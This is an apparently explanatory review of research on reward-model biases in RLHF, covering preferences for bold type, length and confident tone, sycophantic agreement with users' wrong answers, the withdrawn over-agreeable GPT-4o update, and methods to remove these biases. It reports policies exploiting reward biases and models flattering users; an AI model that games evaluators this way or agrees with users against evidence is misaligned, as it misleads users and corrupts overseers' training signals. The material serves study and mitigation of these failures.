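Not all of these are reward models in the strict sense. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic are language models acting as judges, and the pairwise model compares two responses directly. FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM score one response at a time. Zephyr has no separate reward model, so its reward is computed from the probabilities it assigns to each response.

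Bold type is the only feature with a strong and nearly universal effect. Six of the seven evaluators favored it in at least 77% of pairs. The rate at which evaluators favored emojis ranged from 15% to 97%, so a policy could learn to add or avoid them depending on which evaluator it was trained against.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute ArmoRM's lower format bias to the fact that it rates several aspects of content separately. The results for lists and emojis support this. But its preference rates of 27% for links and 28.5% for an affirmative tone are well below the neutral 50%, so it is biased against both features. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. It prefers bold type less strongly than FsfairX does, but lists more strongly.

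People share some of these preferences. In the Chatbot Arena data, the responses users preferred were longer than the ones they rejected and had more bold type, lists and exclamation marks. In other datasets, GPT-4 usually favored the same features more strongly, and it also favored emojis and links, which people did not. The preferred response averaged 20% more words than the rejected one in Chatbot Arena, and 36% more in the AlpacaEval comparisons that GPT-4 judged. People and GPT-4 judged different responses, so this comparison is less controlled than the deletion test. Deletion can also change a response's content, since removing a link removes a source that the reader might want.

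A preference for bold type between otherwise identical responses does little harm in grading if any real difference in content overrides it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found individual cases in which content did not override style, and GPT-4 chose the weaker response because it looked more polished. The RM-Bench benchmark tests this systematically by pairing correct responses with subtly wrong ones and writing both in plain and elaborate styles. In its hard set, the correct response has the plainer style, and many reward models score close to 50%, no better than guessing. These models may still detect the mistakes, because they would get the same score if they rewarded style more than correctness on about half the pairs.

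### Confidence

A reward model should not treat every expression of doubt as a fault. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and +U for the same answer with an expression of uncertainty in front. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank them

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

A correct answer is most useful when stated plainly, while a wrong answer does less harm if it expresses uncertainty. One study tested whether reward models rank answers this way by comparing "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." on four sets of questions covering math, exam subjects, general knowledge and reasoning.

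When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong answer was stated plainly, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already low, to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

A hedged wrong answer should score higher than an unhedged wrong one, but it rarely does. With Skywork-Llama-8B, the hedged answer scored higher in 0.7% of pairs on math questions and in 10% or fewer on the other three sets. The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, the general-knowledge set, where the hedged answer scored higher in 62.6% of pairs.

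Penalizing hedged answers would be reasonable if the reward model did so less on questions where its scores are unreliable. To test this, Fein and colleagues separated the questions that each model answered correctly without hedging from those it got wrong. For the four newer models on math, the plain version of the correct answer scored higher than the hedged version more than 99% of the time in both groups. The AllenAI model again did better on PlausibleQA, where the plain version scored higher 84.6% of the time on questions the model had answered correctly and 23.5% of the time on those it had got wrong.

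The experiment tested one stock phrase attached to very short answers. A chatbot that explained which part of its answer was doubtful, and why, might lose less reward.

Other experiments attach a confidence rating to the answer. According to Fein and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added ratings from 0 to 10 and recorded how the reward changed. Fein and colleagues used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead, because they found that some models favored particular numbers. They identified which label earned the highest reward when attached to each question's correct answer, then correlated that label with whether the reward model had chosen the correct answer over the alternatives when no label was present.

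A well-calibrated reward model would score "high" above "low" on questions it can answer and "low" above "high" on those it cannot, so the correlation would be strong. It was highest for Skywork-Llama-8B, at 0.35, followed by the AllenAI model (0.27), Skywork-Qwen-8B (0.18), Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (0.07) and DeBERTa (almost exactly zero). With a correlation this weak, a claim of high confidence gets about the same reward whether or not the reward model can recognize the answer as correct.

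### Agreement

Much of the work on agreement with the user goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). According to later accounts, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, and preference models often chose such responses over correct ones. Sharma and colleagues also built SycophancyEval, a set of factual questions with versions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one.

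Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used these questions to measure how often the reward favors agreement. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. The researchers scored all 128 and compared the two groups' average scores.

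The reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer. The share was similar for all three models tested, which have about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

So on most prompts, corrections scored higher than agreement. The 30 to 40% may also partly reflect style, because the instructions to support the user probably produced a warmer and more assertive tone, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. They acknowledge that a preference for encouraging language may explain part of the measured gap.

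Fein and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the answers the same and changing only the user's message. They took questions that the reward model answers correctly on its own and added a line in which the user proposes an answer. When the proposal was wrong, Skywork-Qwen-8B still favored it on 24% of questions, Skywork-Llama-8B on 31%, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on 43%, AllenAI-Llama-8B on 58% and DeBERTa on 63%.

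The DeBERTa figure probably reflects unstable judgement more than agreement. When the user proposed the correct answer, DeBERTa favored it on only 60% of questions, even though the test included only questions it had already got right. The AllenAI model's behavior looks much more like sycophancy, since it accepted correct proposals 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time. Results also varied by subject, with Skywork-Llama-8B favoring the user's wrong answer on 51% of math questions but only 12% of PlausibleQA questions.

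Agreement with the user can also be useful, because people who propose an answer are often right. On questions that the AllenAI model got wrong on its own, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer between 70% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. A reward model that ignored the user's opinion would lose this benefit. The error is giving that opinion more weight than the evidence already available to the model.

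In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had made the model excessively agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites OpenAI's explanation that post-training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. This is consistent with the reward-model measurements, but OpenAI's explanation covers only one release, and the effect of a biased reward can't be separated from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

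### Where reward models and people disagree

Math and factual questions can be judged by an absolute standard such as correctness, but most conversation can't, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people. They measured skew and miscalibration on the rewritten pairs. Skew is the share of pairs in which an evaluator favors the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

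| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 13–15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below about 45% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | above 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |
| Flattery | slightly below people | about 50% | 40.6% |

These figures are averages over four reward models. Miscalibration averages 39.4% across the five features, and the limit for length can be calculated from that average and the other four figures.

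People chose the technical version in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The reward models therefore favored jargon more than people did, even though they chose it less than half the time. Two evaluators choosing independently at those rates would disagree on 49% of pairs. The actual disagreement was higher, so the reward models' choices gave no useful information about which version people preferred.

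Miscalibration for structure is low mostly because people and reward models both nearly always chose the structured version. By the same calculation, if each had independently chosen it 89.5% of the time, they would have disagreed on only 19% of pairs, against 13 to 15% in the experiment.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used everyday questions to test reward models trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data. The length bias of these models was opposite to that of the newer models in Fein and colleagues' math test. The direction of a length bias evidently varies with the reward model and perhaps also with the task, so a correction that helps in one setting could do harm in another.

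The flattery test, whose result looks milder than the other measurements of agreement, covers a different behavior. Its questions express opinions on matters such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the rewritten answers validate the user's view, which doesn't require endorsing a factual mistake. Reward models favored these answers about as often as people did. Three proprietary language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, favored them about 75 to 85% of the time.

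The human judgments in these comparisons are noisy. Agreement among the three judges of each pair ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required technical knowledge. In the paper's appendix, the prompt for removing structure is word for word the same as the prompt for removing flattery, which is probably a copying error. If the researchers did use that prompt, both answers in the structure comparisons may have had some structure.

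### Sensitivity to a model's writing style

Language models differ in phrasing even when they give the same answer, and a reward model may score some of these styles higher than others. Fein and colleagues looked for this in 4,800 responses by 24 language models to real users' prompts. They first measured how well each response fits the habits of a particular language model m:

s_m(y|x) = log P_m(y|x) / (number of bytes in y).

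A high value means that the response is likely under m. But predictable text is likely under every model, so they subtracted the median of the same quantity across nine other models. The difference is positive if the response is more typical of m than of the others. They then correlated this difference with the reward.

The mean absolute correlation between reward and how typical a text was of each of the ten language models was only 0.08 to 0.12, or about 1% of the variance in reward rankings. Some individual styles had stronger correlations. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Text typical of the older Llama-2-7B chat model correlated negatively with reward from Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21) but positively with reward from DeBERTa (+0.16).

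This evidence is weaker than the rest because the responses differ in content as well as style. Subtracting the panel median removes what is common to all the models, but not differences in answer quality. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns relatively high probability to good answers, a reward model that recognizes good answers would show the same correlation without any bias. The result persisted when Fein and colleagues changed the panel and the way they normalized the probabilities. These checks do not address the possibility that quality explains the correlation, but rewriting the same answers in different models' styles would.

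If the sensitivity is a real bias, it could have arisen even if raters didn't care about style. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up the style of the language models that wrote their training responses. If one model wrote a large share of the better answers, its typical phrasing would predict the labels even though raters chose those answers for their content.

The backbone is another possible source, as it was for the preferences for "Love" and "Freedom". Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked responses from their own backbone's family slightly higher, but the correlations they report only partly support this explanation. Skywork-Llama-8B favors text typical of its Llama backbone (correlation 0.19). But Skywork-Qwen-8B favors text typical of that same Llama model (0.17) more than text typical of its own Qwen backbone (0.06). For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B,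 the correlation with its own backbone's style is slightly negative.

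## How much of the reward gained in RLHF is due to length

A length bias affects training only if the policy exploits it. A policy can raise its average score by writing more accurate, clearer or longer answers, and the average alone does not show which it did. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much of the increase came from length.

They built their reward models and policies on Llama-7B, using the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD data. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The reference policies were public models that already followed instructions. PPO ran for 150 to 200 steps, and runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no further improvement. For each dataset, they compared the policy's answers to 500 held-out prompts before and after training.

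### Comparing answers of similar length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the average reward before training from the average reward after it. The non-length reward gain is the weighted average of these differences:

non-length reward gain = Σ (n_k / N) · (mean reward after − mean reward before, in bucket k).

Here n_k is the number of answers from both models in bucket k, and N is the total number of answers. Dividing this gain by the overall rise in reward gives the share of that rise that remains when we compare only answers of similar length.

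Suppose there are two buckets, short and long, and 100 answers from each model. Before training, 80 short answers score 0 and 20 long ones score 1, for an average of 0.20. After training, 20 short answers score 0.1 and 80 long ones score 1.1, for an average of 0.90. The average reward rises by 0.70 overall but by only 0.10 within each bucket, so the non-length reward gain is 0.10, or 14% of the total. The other 0.60 arises because 60 more answers are long, and long answers score one point higher than short ones.

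The table gives the measured values. The last column comes from runs with the strict KL penalty, and the others from runs with the standard one.

| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share | Non-length share, strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
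| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

Length therefore accounts for most of the reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD, but for less than half of it on Stack.

Stack may be less of an exception than it looks. Its answers were already long before training, and the experiment cut them off at about 256 tokens, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. Singhal and colleagues offer this explanation and add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length. If the limit is the main reason, the 53.4% reflects the lack of room for longer answers, not a Stack reward model that was better at recognizing good ones.

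The WebGPT figure is weak for a different reason. After standard training, few of the policy's answers were as short as the reference policy's, so the comparison within buckets depends on unusually short answers from the trained policy and unusually long ones from the reference policy. Singhal and colleagues added the strict-penalty runs to address this. On WebGPT, answers from those runs averaged 120 tokens, much closer to the original 100, and length still accounted for about 85% of a much smaller reward gain of 0.20.

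The 2.0% is also less precise than it looks. Average rewards reported elsewhere in the paper imply a total gain of 0.70 on WebGPT, not 0.82. The difference between these totals is six times the non-length gain, so it is safest to read the non-length share as close to zero.

A large share of reward gain not due to length would not prove that the answers improved, because the measure uses the reward model's own scores. A policy that learned to add lists or flattery without writing more would also show a large gain not due to length.

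### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, any 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.64 and any 156-token answer gets the maximum of 1.

To compare the resulting policies, they used AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters with 12 annotators built on OpenAI's language models. The annotators chose between each policy's answer and the reference policy's answer to the same prompt. The table shows how often they chose the policy's answer, with the average length of the policy's answers in tokens in parentheses. A policy no better than the reference would win 50% of the time. The reference policy's answers averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens.

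| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 reference answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences between the two rewards are within sampling error. A reward model that had learned much about answer quality should have clearly beaten the length-only reward.

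The last two rows of the table suggest that the judges did not simply prefer longer answers. Taking the longest of eight samples from the reference policy gave longer answers than the length-only policy did on WebGPT and RLCD, but those answers did no better than ordinary ones. Removing the KL penalty made the length-only policy's answers even longer on both datasets and lowered its win rate. So training with the length reward and the penalty together must have changed something besides length.

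Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty provided pressure toward quality that was otherwise missing. A policy can easily write more by repeating itself, but repetitive text is improbable under the reference policy and so incurs a large penalty. To write more without that penalty, the policy may learn to add description instead.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight samples also comes from the reference policy. Those samples may be long because they go off topic, and training would not necessarily encourage that. PPO may also change answers in ways that have little to do with the reward, which a run with random rewards would help test.

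On Stack, selecting the longest sample gave a 57% win rate, almost the same as full training with the learned reward. This is surprising because Stack had the largest share of reward gain not due to length. That share was half of the gain, yet it apparently did little to raise the win rate, although noise could hide a real benefit of two or three points.

### Does the judge prefer long answers?

Later papers have treated these results as a general rule. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites them for the claim that length explains most of the apparent gain from RLHF in chat. That claim combines a finding about reward, which holds on two of three datasets, with a finding about win rates, which depends on simulated judges. Singhal and colleagues warn that those judges may favor longer answers.

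The concern is justified for similar judges. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own ordinary answers, changing only the instruction about length. It won 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise while keeping all the necessary information.

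Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and then removes the part due to length. For each comparison,

log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh(d/s) + instruction term.

The model term represents the general difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The difference in length is d, its standard deviation is s, and φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning. The tanh function makes each additional word count for less. Setting d to 0 estimates how often the model would win if both answers were the same length.

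For example, if φ is 1 and the other terms are 0, a model whose answers are always one standard deviation longer wins 68% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

With this correction, the win rates for the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo moved to 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of 38 models and the ranking by human users on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

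When the benchmark controlled for length, open models trained with RLHF dropped the most places in the ranking, while a version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's bias toward long answers. This is a good reason to distrust win rates that aren't corrected for length as a measure of what RLHF achieves, including those for the length-only reward.

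The correction is unreliable when a model's answers are almost all longer or almost all shorter than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether every model has given both long and short answers, which are needed to estimate the effect of length. Without both, the equal-length win rate is an extrapolation. Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme case by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, and a safeguard they added lowered it only to 12.2%.

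The WebGPT policy has the same problem, since its answers rarely match the reference policy's in length. Any length-controlled figure for it would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the length effect.

### Padding or information

Length control can also remove a real improvement, if a longer answer wins because it explains more.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy given the prompt, and it usually grows with length.

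They tested the division by changing one part at a time, with GPT-4 as the judge. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Filling an answer with broad, unrelated details also made it lose, even though its entropy was about the same as the original's. Asking for more detail raised the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. The judge evidently responded to the content of the extra words as well as their number.

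People had similar preferences. GPT-4's detailed answers won 61.6% of human comparisons against its ordinary AlpacaEval answers, while its concise answers won only 10.8%. The length-controlled win rates for the same answers were 54.1% and 35.2%. Hu and colleagues take these gaps as evidence that length control is flawed, but that conclusion is too strong, because length control estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long, and the people were comparing answers of different lengths. The gaps do show that a length-controlled score can be a poor guide to which answer people would choose.

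Hu and colleagues also had ten reward models score the three kinds of answer. Every model scored the detailed answers highest and the concise answers lowest. The average scores were 4.09 for detailed, 3.23 for ordinary and 1.16 for concise. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but the people who ranked the answers put them in the same order. In the comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, people usually chose the shorter version.

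To separate the effect of length from the rest of the gain, Hu and colleagues matched each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. They used this method on Tülu 2, a family of open language models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO lengthened the average answer from roughly 190 words to 275.

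| Model size | Gain in win rate, ordinary references | Gain in win rate, matched references | Share remaining, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 53% |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | 56% |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points | 67% |

The last column converts the win rates to log-odds, because the models started from low win rates that differed between the two tests. On that scale, more than half of the improvement remains when the references are similar in length.

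This is much more than the 2% or 27% that remained on WebGPT and RLCD, but the figures measure different things. Singhal and colleagues broke down the score that the policy was trained to increase, while Hu and colleagues broke down the verdicts of a separate judge, after a different kind of training. The matching is also loose because each length range covers 200 words. A 190-word answer can be compared with a 50-word reference, so some of the remaining gain may still come from length.

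### Length and what comes with it

Sorting answers into buckets by length shows that longer answers score higher, but not that length is the reason. If answers of 200 tokens contain more explanation than answers of 100, the reward for that explanation counts as part of the length effect. The non-length reward gain would then understate how much of the gain came from better content.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the general problem with sentiment. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that ignores sentiment but penalizes typos will appear to penalize negative sentiment. Having a language model rewrite each review with the opposite sentiment and comparing the scores doesn't reliably isolate the effect of sentiment, because the language model will often correct the typos as well.

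Their solution is to rewrite twice and compare the two rewritten versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues later did for jargon and other features. This works if the rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction and don't interact with the feature under study. These conditions are harder to meet for length than for sentiment, because shortening an answer usually means cutting content and lengthening it means making up more.

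Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They had GPT-4o-mini change the length of the answers in a single rewrite while keeping their meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. A separate classifier checked that the content had stayed the same. In 47% of the pairs, most of these rewrites reversed the preference of a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

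That is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation is, but the 47% does not apply to preference data as a whole. Kim and colleagues chose pairs in which the longer answer had won, where a length effect is most likely to show up. They also compared rewritten answers with original ones, so GPT-4o-mini's more polished style could have caused some of the reversals. Rewriting both answers would help rule that out.

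Their training results show that a reward model can be biased toward length without making a policy's answers longer. When they trained a policy with PPO against a reward model that strongly favored long answers, the average answer length hardly changed, from 2,061 to 2,048. The win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 25.7% to 28.5%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.0% to 19.0%. Little of this small gain can have come from length. The starting policy already wrote long answers, so, like the Stack policy, it may have had little left to gain by extending them.

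The correlation between length and reward is well established for reward models of that period. *Loose lips sink ships* found it in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. How much of a training gain will come from length also depends on how long the answers already are, how far the policy can move, and what other features the reward model has learned. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy only for harmlessness, its answers did not get longer, although they eventually became strange in other ways.

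### Evidence from newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication, on a current model, of the shares of reward gain not due to length. The original figures were measured on small 2023 models, whose reward models often failed to predict the held-out labels. Developers have since worked to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalize longer answers instead. There is no reason to expect the 2023 percentages to apply to these newer models.

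Answers still get longer during training, but a large gain is possible without the added length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. With a length control added, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The paper describes this improvement as comparable to or better than that of uncontrolled training.

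Length is harder to interpret in reasoning models, because they generate a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a rapid increase in response length during RLHF, most of it in this reasoning. The reward model scored only the final answer, so it could not have directly rewarded the extra reasoning. The report therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking. A total token count for reasoning and answer together can't reveal a length bias by itself.

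In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide the closest recent evidence on length's share of the reward gain. They trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash against the Llama-based Skywork reward model, whose scores correlate only weakly with length among answers to the same prompt. Ordinary training lengthened the output by about 10%, far less than the 130% that Singhal and colleagues saw on WebGPT.

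Weng and colleagues then repeated the training with a small bonus for shorter responses, given only when the reward model already scored the response above average for its prompt. The output was about 32% shorter than after ordinary training and about 25% shorter than before any training. Yet the policies kept 102.0% and 98.4% of the average gain on three benchmarks, so the gain did not depend on producing more text. Two other methods of length control shortened the output by a similar amount but kept only 68 to 76% of the gain, which suggests that less selective shortening can remove useful content.

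This result measures benchmark scores, not reward, so it can't be compared with the earlier estimates of how much of the reward gain is not due to length. The token counts also include the models' reasoning, so much of the saving could have come from shorter reasoning, with the answers that the judge read staying nearly as long as before.

Although the average score rose, the reward model led GLM-4.7-Flash to follow instructions less well. With ordinary training, its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 53.0 to 40.1, while its creative writing score, judged by a language model, rose from 47.5 to 80.6. With the length bonus, its IFBench score was 39.0. Length probably explains little of this model's improvement.

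## Removing an inherited bias and what optimization does next

Developers can try to remove a length bias from the preference data, from the reward model or during reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues tried all three on their 2023 models and found no method that worked on every dataset.

### Changing the preference data

Length balancing removes the length imbalance in the labels. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was, in steps of 10 tokens, and made the distribution symmetric. For example, if the preferred answer is 20 to 30 tokens longer in 120 pairs and shorter by the same amount in 80, dropping 40 of the 120 makes the two groups equal, so length no longer predicts the label in those pairs.

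Random re-pairing instead adds new pairs, each made of an answer to the prompt and an answer written for a different prompt. The on-topic answer is labeled as the better one. Either answer may be longer, so length does little to predict the label.

The table compares these repairs with standard training and with training only on pairs where an earlier model had low confidence. Each cell gives accuracy on held-out labels, then the correlation between reward and length.

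| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random re-pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length but left a reward model barely better than chance. A model that ignores length should lose some accuracy, because the held-out labels still favor longer answers. But always picking the longer answer would have scored 55.7%, so the balanced model had evidently learned very little about content. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

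Random re-pairing was the only fix that weakened the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 still remained, perhaps because an off-topic answer is easy to spot, so the reward model learns little from such pairs about the difference between two relevant answers.

The reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the quality of the policy trained against it. On Stack, balancing lowered that accuracy by eight points, but PPO against the balanced model produced shorter answers that the simulated annotators preferred to standard PPO's 57% of the time.

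### Changing the reinforcement learning

Singhal and colleagues also left the reward model alone and changed how PPO used it. One change was a length penalty,

adjusted reward = r(x, y) + (1 − length/N) · s,

where N is a length the policy should not exceed and s is a running average of the standard deviation of the rewards. An answer of length N gets no bonus, and a very short one gets almost one standard deviation.

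Another change, reward scaling, subtracts the running mean of the rewards and divides by s. Dividing by s has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by s, so reward scaling also changes the strength of optimization. The remaining two changes are the stricter KL penalty and replacing overlong answers in each batch with others.

The table shows how often the simulated annotators preferred each policy to the one from standard PPO. The average answer length in tokens is in parentheses. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

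| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72) |
| Stricter KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Overlong answers replaced | 48% (127) | failed | failed |

Reward scaling on WebGPT gave the best result, keeping nearly all of the improvement while adding 28 tokens instead of 130. On the other two datasets, every change that trained successfully lost much of the improvement.

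All successful runs still produced longer answers than the reference policy and earned less reward than standard PPO. Singhal and colleagues also found that length accounted for about the same share of the reward gain as before. The changes mostly reduced the policy's reward gain without shifting it toward other features.

### Learning length separately

A developer can also keep the biased labels and train the reward model to score the length effect separately. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) do this in *ODIN* by putting two output heads on one network. The preference loss uses the sum of the two scores, while extra terms push one score to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. After training, they discard the length head and optimize the policy against the other head.

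*Loose lips sink ships* uses two models, which it calls experts. One learns what people want, and the other gets a disrupted input that makes length easier to learn than meaning. Multiplying the two experts' Bradley-Terry probabilities and rescaling them amounts to adding their gaps in score:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(main gap + length gap).

Suppose the longer answer wins and the length expert already supplies a gap of +2. If the main expert's gap is still 0, the gradient on that gap has size 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, instead of the 0.5 it would have without the length expert. If the shorter answer wins, the size is 0.88. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter answer wins.

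If longer answers win because they explain more, both methods discard some of the credit for explanation along with the length effect.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues repair a trained reward model without retraining it. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. If the model represents a feature such as verbosity along a single direction in the space of these vectors, researchers can find that direction and delete it.

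To find it, they collect examples that differ mainly in the feature, such as verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems. They average the activations of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p. They then replace h with

h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

The product p · h measures how far the activation extends along p. With α = 1, the formula removes that component entirely. To remove several biases at once, the method makes their directions perpendicular to each other and subtracts the component along each.

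Most reward models end with a weighted sum, r = w · h + constant. For these models, the repair changes the score by −α (w · p)(p · h). Suppose w · p is −2, and p · h is 0.5 for a concise solution and 3 for a verbose one. Before the repair, verbosity lowers the second solution's score by 5 points relative to the first. With α = 1, the repair removes that difference.

The table shows the repair's effect on three biases, with values before and after in each cell. The first two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer becomes verbose or hedged. The third gives the standard deviation of accuracy across answer positions on multiple-choice math questions. An unbiased model would score zero for verbosity and position.

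| Reward model | Verbose | Hedged | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | −9.4 → +3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | −27.1 → −0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | −30.6 → +1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | −23.1 → −1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | −22.6 → −0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 |

The method removes DeBERTa's bias toward verbose solutions and most of the newer models' bias against them. It works most consistently on hedging bias and least consistently on position bias, where it barely helps some models.

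The penalty on hedging had also been partly masking a useful distinction between questions the model could answer and those it couldn't. Before the repair, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of a correct PlausibleQA answer to the hedged one 98.8% of the time on questions it got right and 87.2% on those it got wrong. Afterwards, it did so 74.3% and 23.1% of the time. But a plain correct answer should never score below a hedged one, and this now happened about a quarter of the time even on questions the model got right.

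Full removal can also delete information. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for low, medium and high stated confidence, the correlation between the preferred label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which was already better calibrated, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the component (α = 0.5) left it unchanged for that model.

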